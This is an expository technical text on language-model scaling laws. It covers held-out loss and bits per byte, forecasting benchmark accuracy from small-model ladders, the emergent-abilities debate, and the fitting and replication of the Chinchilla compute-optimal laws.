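Researchers usually score each trained model on the ladder by its held-out loss, because loss changes smoothly with size. But developers mostly want to know what a model can do, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points to evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on practical tasks. Many researchers therefore also test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmark scores are much harder to extrapolate than loss.

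### Choosing the held-out text

The held-out text has to be the same for every model and absent from the training data. Large models memorize more than small ones, so held-out passages that leak into training lower the loss most for the largest models and make the curve of loss against model size too steep.

Developers can use a held-out sample of the training data to measure the loss that training directly reduces, and text from other sources to see how far the improvement carries over. Many use a mixture. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports that the validation set for OLMo 3, an open model family, has 18,523 documents from web pages, books, Reddit, Wikipedia, scientific papers and code.

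The choice of held-out text matters most when researchers use ladders to compare training datasets. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) plots scores on CoQA, a question-answering benchmark, against held-out loss for models trained on two public collections, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher when the held-out text was C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it was code in 100 programming languages. This is probably because RedPajama contains code and C4 contains little, so a C4 model has to be better overall to reach the same loss on code.

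### Loss per token and bits per byte

Because loss is an average over tokens, it depends on the tokenizer. Longer tokens mean fewer pieces, each harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. Bits per byte divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × L / ln 2,

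where L is the loss per token in nats.

The correction can be large. In *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which covers 80 models, the average token in English encyclopedia articles was between 3.59 and 4.46 bytes long, depending on the tokenizer. A loss of 2.00 nats per token with the shortest tokens equals 0.80 bits per byte. A model that predicts the text equally well using the longest tokens has a loss of 2.49 nats per token. This gap of 0.49 is larger than the drop of 0.45 that the joint loss law predicts between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The range was wider for encyclopedia articles in other languages, from 1.88 to 4.17 bytes.

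The ranking can also reverse when the unit of measurement changes. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) compares ways of writing molecules as text. SELFIES had the lowest loss per token, but its loss per molecule was higher than that of the older SMILES notation because it uses about 155 tokens per molecule, against 47 for SMILES.

If every model in a ladder uses the same tokenizer, converting to bits per byte multiplies every loss on a given text by the same constant, which rescales E, A and B but doesn't change the exponents. The conversion matters when researchers compare ladders that use different tokenizers, or change the vocabulary as models grow.

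Even then, bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, considered untrained models that give all V vocabulary entries equal probability. Such a model's bits per byte is the number of tokens per byte times log₂ V. A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte but raises log₂ V, and on English web text the product was lowest at about 24,000 entries. With two published tokenizers of about 200,000 entries each, the untrained models' scores differed by 0.88 bits per byte. Most tokenizers give common strings their own entries, so even a model that has learned nothing assigns common text a higher probability than rare text.

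The same paper analyzes 85 trained models that differ mainly in their tokenizer. On four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte on the benchmark's text and the benchmark score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, whereas a useful predictor would have a correlation close to −1. However, in their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues cite a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss tracks ability across sizes, architectures and tokenizers, provided that the training data stay the same. The results may differ because the 85 models were of similar size and their scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as repeated runs would, whereas a ladder covers a wide range of losses. Using the target model's tokenizer at every size avoids the problem.

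### Different texts improve at different rates

An average loss can hide large differences between kinds of text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models to measure these differences, 85 on each of three datasets, with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations per run. They divided the loss on one kind of text by the loss on a reference text and fitted the ratio as a power of compute:

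ratio = γ × C^Δ.

Here γ sets the initial gap and Δ is the reference text's scaling exponent minus the other text's. If the other text starts with a higher loss, the gap closes as compute grows when Δ is negative and widens when Δ is positive.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the gaps between subjects narrowed. In one series, the loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over the range of compute, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61. Regional varieties of written English did not converge in this way. Compared with American English, Canadian English improved by an extra 0.3 to 0.5 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, while Nigerian English fell behind by 0.3 to 0.8 percent and Sri Lankan English by 0.5 to 0.9 percent. Varieties with more English-speaking internet users tended to improve faster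 (correlation of about 0.8).

In those experiments, model size and data grew together. When Held and colleagues varied them separately, increasing model size changed the gaps between regional varieties, while adding tokens at a fixed size left the gaps almost unchanged. This suggests that parameter count has its own effect on what a model learns, but they tested added tokens at only one model size, 40 million parameters. The formula also has no term for irreducible loss, so two texts that differ only in irreducible loss can appear to improve at different rates.

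When loss falls at different rates on different kinds of text, a power law fitted to the average can also forecast too low a loss for larger models. Suppose two kinds of text each have a reducible loss of 1.00 at 100 million parameters, with exponents of 0.2 and 0.4. Their average falls to 0.515 at 1 billion parameters, and a power law through these two points forecasts 0.136 at 100 billion. The true average is 0.157, because the text that improves more slowly accounts for a growing share of the remaining loss. Recording the loss separately for each kind of text takes almost no extra work and lets the researcher see the different rates before fitting.

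### Why benchmark scores are harder to fit

A model that guesses on four-option questions is right 25 percent of the time. If all the small models score about 25 percent, their results give almost no information about when the score will rise. Benchmarks that require a written answer have the same problem when scores are near zero. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the models on the Delphi ladder trained with less than 10²² operations solved only 0.5 to 2 percent, as van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) report in *Hinted Scaling Laws*.

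Accuracy also gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose the correct answer has ten tokens, each with the same loss L, and L halves whenever the parameter count grows tenfold. The probability of producing the whole answer is then e^(−10L).

| Parameters | Loss per answer token | Probability of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.000 | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 0.500 | 0.7% |
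| 10 billion | 0.250 | 8.2% |
| 100 billion | 0.125 | 28.7% |
| 1 trillion | 0.063 | 53.5% |

The loss follows an exact power law, but accuracy is almost zero for the first two models and then climbs steeply. A researcher with only the first two scores could easily conclude that larger models would fail at the task too.

Multiple-choice accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. A larger model can assign the correct answer a higher probability than a smaller model does and still choose wrongly if it assigns an even higher probability to a wrong option.

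Benchmark scores are also noisy. With n questions and a true accuracy p, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50 percent accuracy this is 2.2 points for OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, and 0.4 points for MMLU, which has 14,042. If a tenfold increase in size raises accuracy by 10 points, a doubling raises it by only 3, which is not much more than the standard error on OpenBookQA. Some of the noise cancels when all models answer the same questions, but a different set of 500 questions could still give a different curve.

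The format of the questions also affects how closely loss follows compute. Held and colleagues tested three formats on MMLU. When the model saw the options and was scored only on the answer's letter, compute explained 28 percent of the variation in the correct answer's loss. When the model saw only the question and was scored on the answer's text, compute explained 68 percent, but the best accuracy fell from 82.0 to 57.7 percent. When the model saw the options and was scored on the letter and text together, compute explained 61 percent and the best accuracy was 81.3 percent.

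### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. It concluded that extrapolating from small models couldn't predict such abilities. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many sudden gains were artifacts of the metric. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, accuracy jumped on tasks where the probability of the correct tokens improved smoothly, as in the table above.

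In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues objected to the smoother metrics. One of these is the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Suppose a model ignores the question and always gives the first of four options a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. If the correct answers are evenly spread across the options, its average Brier score is 1.02. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, which is better, though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

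Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The dispute is partly about the definition of emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under a binary metric but gradual under a finer one.

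A researcher can forecast from a ladder without settling the definition. A smooth metric provides a usable signal from the small models, but the researcher still has to relate that metric to the score they want to forecast.

### The OLMo ladder

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, made this connection in two steps. They trained models with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained each size at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, for a total of 16 runs and 5.2 × 10²¹ operations. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion.

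The whole ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two target models. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run, and were trained on roughly 570 and 380 tokens per parameter. The forecasts therefore extrapolated beyond the ladder in model size, amount of data and tokens per parameter.

The task loss is the loss on the text of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. To predict it from model size and amount of training data, Bhagia and colleagues fitted the joint loss law for each benchmark to the 16 final task losses, each averaged over the last five checkpoints of its run to reduce noise.

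**From task loss to accuracy.** They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, in which L is the task loss:

Accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

For MMLU the fitted values were a = −0.74, k = 4.83, L₀ = 0.62 and b = 1.00. These give an accuracy of 41 percent at a task loss of 0.9, 48 percent at 0.8 and 56 percent at 0.7. At very high losses the curve levels off at 26 percent, close to the accuracy expected from guessing.

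For this step they could use about 1,400 checkpoints from all stages of training. A checkpoint from the middle of a run gives a poor estimate of what a model of that size can achieve, but it still shows what accuracy accompanies a given loss. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, because the small models never came near the top of the curve.

The first formula gives a target's task loss, and the second converts that loss into a forecast of the target's accuracy. The table gives the errors in percentage points. The noise column shows the standard deviation of the task loss over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder run.

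| Benchmark | Questions | Noise in task loss | Error, 7 billion | Error, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.0026 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.0019 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 0.0024 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.0007 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 0.0056 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 0.0047 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 0.0045 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
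| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0.0037 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

For the first four benchmarks, the forecasts were within about 2 points of the actual accuracy for both target models. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The worst forecasts were for ARC, a set of school science questions. On its harder part, ARC-Challenge, the errors were about 17 percent of the actual accuracy.

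On ARC, both steps made the forecast accuracy too low, because the first overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter target on ARC-Challenge, separate errors of 7.0 and 7.6 percent combined into one of 16.9 percent. A steep sigmoid also magnifies errors in the loss. At the steepest point of each fitted curve, an error of 0.05 in the task loss changes the forecast accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CommonsenseQA, 6 on ARC-Challenge and 12 on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag forecasts were good only because the first step predicted the task loss to within about 1 percent.

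The fitted size exponent α ranged from 0.20 on HellaSwag to 0.79 on ARC-Challenge. This wide spread suggests that on some benchmarks, 16 runs weren't enough to reliably separate the effect of size from that of data. That is consistent with this ladder failing Kricheli and colleagues' test.

### Warning signs before the target run

Bhagia and colleagues recommend checking the noise between checkpoints before trusting a forecast. Over ten benchmarks, including two they had left out of the main analysis as too noisy, the noise in the task loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the size of the second step's error for the smaller target. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the correlation comes from one very noisy benchmark, WinoGrande. Without WinoGrande, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.3. The correlation with the error of the complete forecast is also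 about 0.3 over all ten benchmarks. Low noise was still a good sign, since the four benchmarks with the least noise had the four best forecasts.

The forecasts also depend on which loss links the two steps. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with the loss on general web text, the ARC-Challenge error for the smaller target fell from 10.4 points to 0.9, while the HellaSwag error rose from 1.2 to 3.7. The general loss did better on average across the eight benchmarks, with errors of about 2.0 and 3.5 points for the two targets, but they preferred the task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions. The errors are known only after the target is trained, so a developer can't use them beforehand to choose the better loss for each benchmark.

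In all these results, the model sees only the question and assigns a loss to the text of each option. When the models had to pick a letter from a list of options, the small ones stayed at chance, so Bhagia and colleagues couldn't fit the second step to the ladder. They had to fit it to checkpoints from the target models, which took about half of the smaller target's training and a quarter of the larger one's. The MMLU forecasts were then within half a point, but by then the developer has already spent much of the budget that the forecast was meant to protect.

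### Fitting accuracy directly

The two steps would be unnecessary if accuracy itself followed a simple law. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy and C is training compute. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The ten-token example above follows a law of this form, with parameter count in place of compute. The logarithm of its accuracy is −10L, so if the loss is a power law, the negative log accuracy is one too. Krajewski and colleagues offer no such derivation and present their formula as an empirical regularity.

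A direct fit to models trained at 20 tokens per parameter predicted the scores of larger held-out runs with an average error of 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks. In a separate comparison on the researchers' own data, the direct fit had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points.

Bhagia and colleagues had also tried to predict accuracy in one step, and their errors averaged more than 30 points. The two experiments differ in nearly everything that affects how hard a fit is.

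| | Bhagia and colleagues, one step | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns in the formula | 7 | 2 |
| Inputs | Parameters and tokens | Compute |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 to 200, with targets near 380 and 570 | 20 throughout |
| Runs near chance | Included | Left out if less than 5 points above chance |
| Compute of the target relative to the largest fitted run | About 80 and 200 times | Up to 6.7 times |

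The one-step formula has seven unknowns and only 16 final scores per benchmark to fit, so the data barely constrained it. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve didn't depend on model size at all, a clear sign that the fit had failed. The one-step formula did worse than the two-step method on only four of the eight benchmarks, so a few very bad forecasts must account for most of its average error. The second step of the two-step method has a large advantage here because it can use 1,400 checkpoints.

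A direct fit with few enough unknowns can also handle size and data separately. Krajewski and colleagues fitted −ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β, which has four unknowns, and predicted held-out runs to within 1.8 points on average. These runs either used more compute than any in the fit or had 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study. The direct method is reasonable for a modest extrapolation from models that already score above chance. Nobody has shown that it works at 80 or 200 times the compute, and a ladder of very small models may have no runs left once those near chance are removed.

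Van Adrichem and colleagues get a signal from models that score near zero by making the benchmark easier. In one version, they give the model the first part of a worked solution as a hint and vary the hint's length. Accuracy rises smoothly with hint length, even for these models. They fit a single curve to compute and hint length together, then set hint length to zero to forecast accuracy on the original benchmark. One such forecast for the largest Delphi model was within 3 points of its actual score. The method needs a correct worked solution for every question, and it helps little with models too weak to use a partial solution.

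### Predicting the rest of a run

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the formula with a small neural network called NeuNeu. They trained it on 144 public training runs of models between 90 million and 1 billion parameters, with scores on 66 benchmark tasks. NeuNeu predicts a model's accuracy over the last 80 percent of training from its accuracy over the first 20 percent and the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens of a held-out text. Its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid mapping average loss to accuracy.

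Each method had an advantage in this comparison. Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoid the true future loss, which a forecaster wouldn't have, and gave NeuNeu early scores from the run it was predicting, which the sigmoid didn't get. In their ablations, about 90 percent of the improvement came from using a neural network with those early scores, and only about 10 percent from the token probabilities.

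NeuNeu also needs the first fifth of the target model's training, so unlike a ladder, it can't help a developer decide whether to start a large run. It can help them decide whether to continue a run or which of two runs to keep. It correctly predicted which run would finish better in 77 percent of pairs, against 64 percent for the sigmoid.

### How many benchmarks scale predictably

The researchers in the studies above chose their own benchmarks, in several cases because scores on them changed predictably with scale. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues examined a broader set, the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models, to see whether accuracy was linear in a simple transformation of held-out loss. It was on 18 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, performance fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to judge.

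The figure of 39 percent describes one collection of models and tasks, and a task can show a clear trend in one experiment but not in another. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide, a public suite of small models, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but it did show one over the wider range in Gadre and colleagues' data.

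A benchmark's trend on someone else's ladder is weak evidence that its scores will be predictable on a new one. Researchers who drop noisy or irregular benchmarks should set the rule for doing so before they see the target model's scores, and report how many they dropped. Otherwise, the average error covers only the benchmarks that were easy to predict.

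## Fitting the scaling law to the results

Researchers fit a curve to their losses to forecast the loss of a larger model or to find the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split in three ways, which later papers call Approaches 1, 2 and 3. Only Approach 3 fits the joint loss law, so it is the only one that also predicts the loss for any combination of model size and amount of data.

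All three treat the best parameter count and token count as powers of compute:

N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b.

Since C ≈ 6ND, a and b add up to 1. If both are 0.5, size and data grow in equal proportion.

### Approach 1: the lowest loss at each level of compute

Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size four times, with cosine schedules whose lengths varied by up to a factor of 16. They smoothed and interpolated each training curve to get a loss for every amount of compute along the run. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had processed by then. They fitted a straight line to each of these two quantities against compute, on logarithmic scales, and got a = 0.50 for model size and b = 0.50 for tokens.

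The method gets many data points from each run, but it compares models before training ends and the learning rate has finished falling. This probably did little harm here, because every selected point came from the last 15 percent of a run. The 1,500 points are also far from independent, since neighboring ones usually come from the same run.

### Approach 2: a parabola for each compute budget

Near its lowest point, an IsoFLOP curve looks much like a parabola when the horizontal axis is the logarithm of model size. Approach 2 uses this in three steps:

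1. Choose several compute budgets, and at each one train models of different sizes to the end of a matched schedule.
2. For each budget, fit L = p(log N)² + q log N + r. The lowest point of this parabola is at log N = −q/(2p), which gives the best size for the budget.
3. Plot the logarithm of the best size against the logarithm of compute and fit a straight line. Its slope is a.

Hoffmann and colleagues got a = 0.49 and b = 0.51 with nine budgets. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the calculation needs only polynomial fits and that DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all used it.

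### Approach 3: all five constants at once

Approach 3 fits E, A, B, α and β together to the final losses of all the runs. The best split then follows from the constants by calculus. With compute fixed, D = C/(6N), so the reducible loss depends on N alone:

A × N^(−α) + B × (C/6)^(−β) × N^β.

The first term falls as the model grows, and the second rises because a larger model gets fewer tokens. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and simplifying gives

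α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

At the best split, then, the size penalty times α equals the data penalty times β. Substituting D = C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^b,

where

a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)).

The exponent for size, a, has β in its numerator, and the exponent for data, b, has α. If α is large, the size penalty shrinks quickly as parameters are added, so a small increase in parameters is enough and most of the additional compute should go to data. If α and β are equal, a and b are both 0.5.

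The table gives the three estimates from 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated each analysis on random subsets of the data, and the intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the resulting estimates.

| Method | Estimate of a | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Approach 1, lowest points on training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| Approach 2, IsoFLOP parabolas | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| Approach 3, direct fit of the joint loss law | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

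For the compute used to train Gopher, Approach 1 recommended about 67 billion parameters and the direct fit only 40 billion, although Hoffmann and colleagues described the three results as comparable. The interval for the direct fit is only 0.001 wide and overlaps neither of the others. Both discrepancies turned out to be caused by a faulty fit.

### How the direct fit works

A computer finds the five constants by trial. It starts from a guess, measures how badly the law misses the observed losses, and adjusts the constants until the total error stops falling. Hoffmann and colleagues worked with logarithms throughout. The predicted log loss is

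log L̂ = log(e^(log E) + e^(log A − α log N) + e^(log B − β log D)),

and the computer adjusts log E, log A and log B instead of E, A and B. An exponential is always positive, so none of the three can become negative. The error for each run is r = log L̂ − log L, which for small errors is nearly the same as the relative error. A miss of 1 percent therefore counts the same at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 2.

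Ordinary least squares would add up the squares of these errors, and a single bad run could then pull the whole curve toward itself. The Huber loss limits this. It is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ × (|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ,

so it grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001. The table shows how much a run adds to the total, relative to a run with an error of 0.1 percent.

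| Error of the run | Squared error | Huber loss, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 1 percent | 100 | 19 |
| 10 percent | 10,000 | 199 |

One run that is off by 10 percent counts as much as a hundred runs that are off by 1 percent if the fit uses squared errors, but only as much as ten or eleven if it uses the Huber loss.

Changing the random seed moves the loss by roughly 0.8 percent, eight times the chosen δ, so most runs fall in the range where the Huber loss grows in proportion to the error. The fit therefore comes close to minimizing the sum of absolute errors, and the curve follows the middle of the points the way a median does.

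Hoffmann and colleagues found that a larger δ in the Huber loss made the law fit the small runs too closely and predict large held-out runs poorly, while a smaller δ changed nothing. The runs with less compute had larger errors, so the loss in effect treated them as outliers, and the large runs determined more of the curve. This helps when forecasting the performance of large models, but it can also hide a flaw in the formula, because if all the small models fall on the same side of the curve, the cause is probably not noise.

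The fitting algorithm can also settle on the wrong values. Hoffmann and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that reduces the total error step by step, using the error's slope and an estimate of its curvature. (*How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that Adam and similar optimizers, which train the language models themselves, may be less suitable here.) L-BFGS stops at a local minimum, and the error may be lower elsewhere, so the team ran it from every point on a grid and kept the best result. The grid had five values each for α and β (0 to 2), five for log E (−1 to 1), and six each for log A and log B (0 to 25), which gave 4,500 starting points. They also checked that the best starting point was not at the edge of the grid, since a better one might then have lain just outside.

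The fitted law can depend on where the search starts. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, refitted the Hoffmann data in several ways. When they started the search from the published 2022 constants, it ended almost exactly where it began. Searching from the full grid of 4,500 starting points led to a different law with a lower total error.

### The replication of the 2022 fit

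Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish a table of their results, so Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a scatter plot. The plot was stored as vector graphics, so the file contained the coordinates of every point. The horizontal position gave the compute of each run, the vertical position gave the model size, and the color gave the loss. The color scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of the losses to about 0.01.

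They recovered 245 runs and excluded five that had very few tokens per parameter and losses up to 70 percent above those of comparable runs. They then repeated Approach 3 on the remaining 240. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Constant | Published in 2022, unrounded | Refitted, 240 runs | Refitted, all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
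| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| a | 0.46 | 0.513 (0.02) | 0.512 (0.03) |

The refitted value of a agrees with Approaches 1 and 2, so the joint loss law did not cause the 2022 discrepancy. B and β are much less certain than a. Adding five runs to a set of 240 multiplied B by six but barely changed a.

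Two mistakes explain the published values, and the smaller one was rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data penalty about 13 percent too large, or about 0.04 nats. This rounding caused most of the visible misfit between the printed law and the recovered data.

The more serious mistake made the optimizer stop too early. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. An average over several hundred runs is several hundred times smaller than the sum, so the improvement from each step soon fell below the threshold at which the algorithm stops. One of the lead authors confirmed this after the replication appeared.

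Early stopping also explains the narrow interval. Researchers often estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, in which they draw a random sample of the runs, refit the law, and repeat this many times to see how much the constants vary. If each refit stops almost where it starts, the constants barely vary. Besiroglu and colleagues ran 4,000 refits to convergence, and their 80 percent interval for *a* was about 0.05 wide, fifty times the published width. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 600,000 training runs.

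Reading losses from colors may have added noise and widened the interval. To test this, Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, decoded 115 runs from another figure in the source paper, which shows loss by position instead of color. They found a ≈ 0.50 with an interval about 0.045 wide. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the finished fit's constants. Both teams used runs from the same experiments, so their agreement confirms the recovered data and the width of the interval but is not new evidence for the law.

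The next table shows what each set of constants recommends for Chinchilla's training compute, about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

| Constants | Best size | Best amount of data | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| 2022, unrounded | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refitted, 240 runs | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the refitted law but not the published one. By the refitted law, the 32-billion-parameter model would have a loss only 0.007 nats above the best possible, because loss changes little near the optimum, but a model with the best split between parameters and tokens would reach the same loss with about 20 percent less compute.

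The correction also affects comparisons between models. Gopher's predicted loss is 0.05 nats higher than Chinchilla's with the unrounded 2022 constants, but only 0.03 higher with the refitted ones.

Other fits have also failed to reach the lowest error, as the 2022 paper's did. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed an algorithm that can prove how close a fit is to the lowest possible error. On four published ladders, the standard search from 3,125 starting points ended with an error 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. Like the 2022 paper, they averaged the Huber losses and kept the optimizer's default settings, so some of this excess error may have the same cause. Even reaching the minimum leaves the forecast uncertain, because fits with nearly equal errors can extrapolate very differently.

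A perfect fit can't correct a formula that is slightly wrong. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares the joint loss law with two flexible methods, a small neural network and kernel regression, on the 245 recovered runs. On runs left out of the fit, the flexible methods had almost half the squared error of the joint loss law. The 245 runs include the five that the law describes worst, which may account for part of the difference. Flexible methods also give no constants to interpret, and their accuracy between known points is weak evidence of their accuracy far beyond them.

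### When the parabolas mislead

Doubts about Approach 3 made Approach 2 look like the safer choice. Czech and colleagues tested Approach 2 on noise-free losses calculated from a known scaling law, so any error had to come from the method.

Approach 2 recovers the true split exactly if α and β are equal and each group of model sizes is centered on the best size. The IsoFLOP curve is then symmetric on a logarithmic axis, and the fitted parabola has its minimum at the same model size as the curve. If α is larger than β, the curve rises more steeply toward small models than toward large ones. Because a parabola is symmetric, its minimum shifts toward the shallower side, and the method selects a model that is too large and trained on too few tokens.

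The size of the error depends on how widely the model sizes are spread. The table gives the shortfall in recommended tokens for Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents and for a more lopsided law in which α is three times β.

| Sizes in each group, relative to the best size | α = 0.34, β = 0.28 | α three times β |
|---|---|---|
| From half to twice | 0.3 percent | 1.7 percent |
| From a sixteenth to sixteen times | 5.1 percent | 23 percent |

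The shift is the same at every budget, so it moves the line of best sizes up or down without changing its slope. The fit therefore recovers the exponents a and b correctly, but every recommended size is wrong by the same factor. Czech and colleagues also give a figure of 4.1 percent for the wide spread with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, but this is the relative error in the fitted line's intercept, which is itself a logarithm.

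In a real experiment, the researcher doesn't know the best size in advance, so the groups will be off-center. If every group is off by the same factor, the slope is again unaffected. Narrow groups then give a larger error than wide ones, unlike in the table, because few of their models lie near the true minimum. If the groups are well centered at low budgets but drift away at high ones, the slope is wrong, and the error grows as the fit is extrapolated further. In simulations that combined the lopsided law with a drift to three times the best token count, the recommended number of tokens was up to 35 percent off.

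Czech and colleagues recovered Meta's IsoFLOP results for Llama 3 from a published figure. Their Approach 2 fit reproduced Meta's exponent for data, 0.537. They extrapolated it to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the training compute of the largest Llama 3 model, and compared it with a direct fit to the same points. Approach 2 gave about 60 percent more tokens than the direct fit and, at the same compute, a model nearly 40 percent smaller. According to the direct fit, the best split between parameters and tokens would reach the same loss as Approach 2's with 6.5 percent less compute, saving about $1.4 million (90 percent interval, $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

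Unequal exponents explain very little of this gap. The Llama 3 exponents are nearly equal, and in a simulation with those exponents and drifting groups, only 0.2 percent of the compute was wasted. Most of the gap comes from particular features of the real data. When Czech and colleagues removed points far to one side of a minimum and budgets whose curves were too flat to show a minimum, the two methods nearly agreed. On the Hoffmann data, the same filtering reduced the estimated waste from 37.9 to 12.5 percent. All these figures assume the direct fit is correct, and nobody has trained large models at both splits to see which is better.

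Approach 2 is also less precise than a direct fit, even when it is unbiased. With equal exponents, centered groups and realistic noise, its estimates had about eight times the variance of those from a direct fit to the same runs. A researcher who prefers parabolas should use sizes within a factor of about four of the expected best, check that each curve has several points on both sides of its minimum, and compare the result with a direct fit.

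### Searching only the two exponents

Many researchers avoid the direct fit because it has a reputation for being unstable. Near the best fit, a small change to A or B barely affects the total error, while a small change to α or β affects it a great deal. In one example from Czech and colleagues, the total error was 3.5 × 10¹¹ times as sensitive in the steepest direction as in the flattest. An optimizer can therefore stop after finding the exponents but before finding A and B, because the error is barely improving.

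Their remedy rests on a simple property of the joint loss law. Once α and β have fixed values, N^(−α) and D^(−β) are just known numbers for each run, and

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

is an ordinary linear regression with three coefficients. Linear regression has an exact solution that needs no starting point. The computer therefore only has to search for α and β:

1. Lay a grid over plausible values of the two exponents, for example 32 values of each.
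2. At each of the 1,024 grid points, solve for E, A and B by least squares, requiring that none of them be negative, and record the total squared error.
3. Start a local search from the best grid point, solving for E, A and B again at every step.

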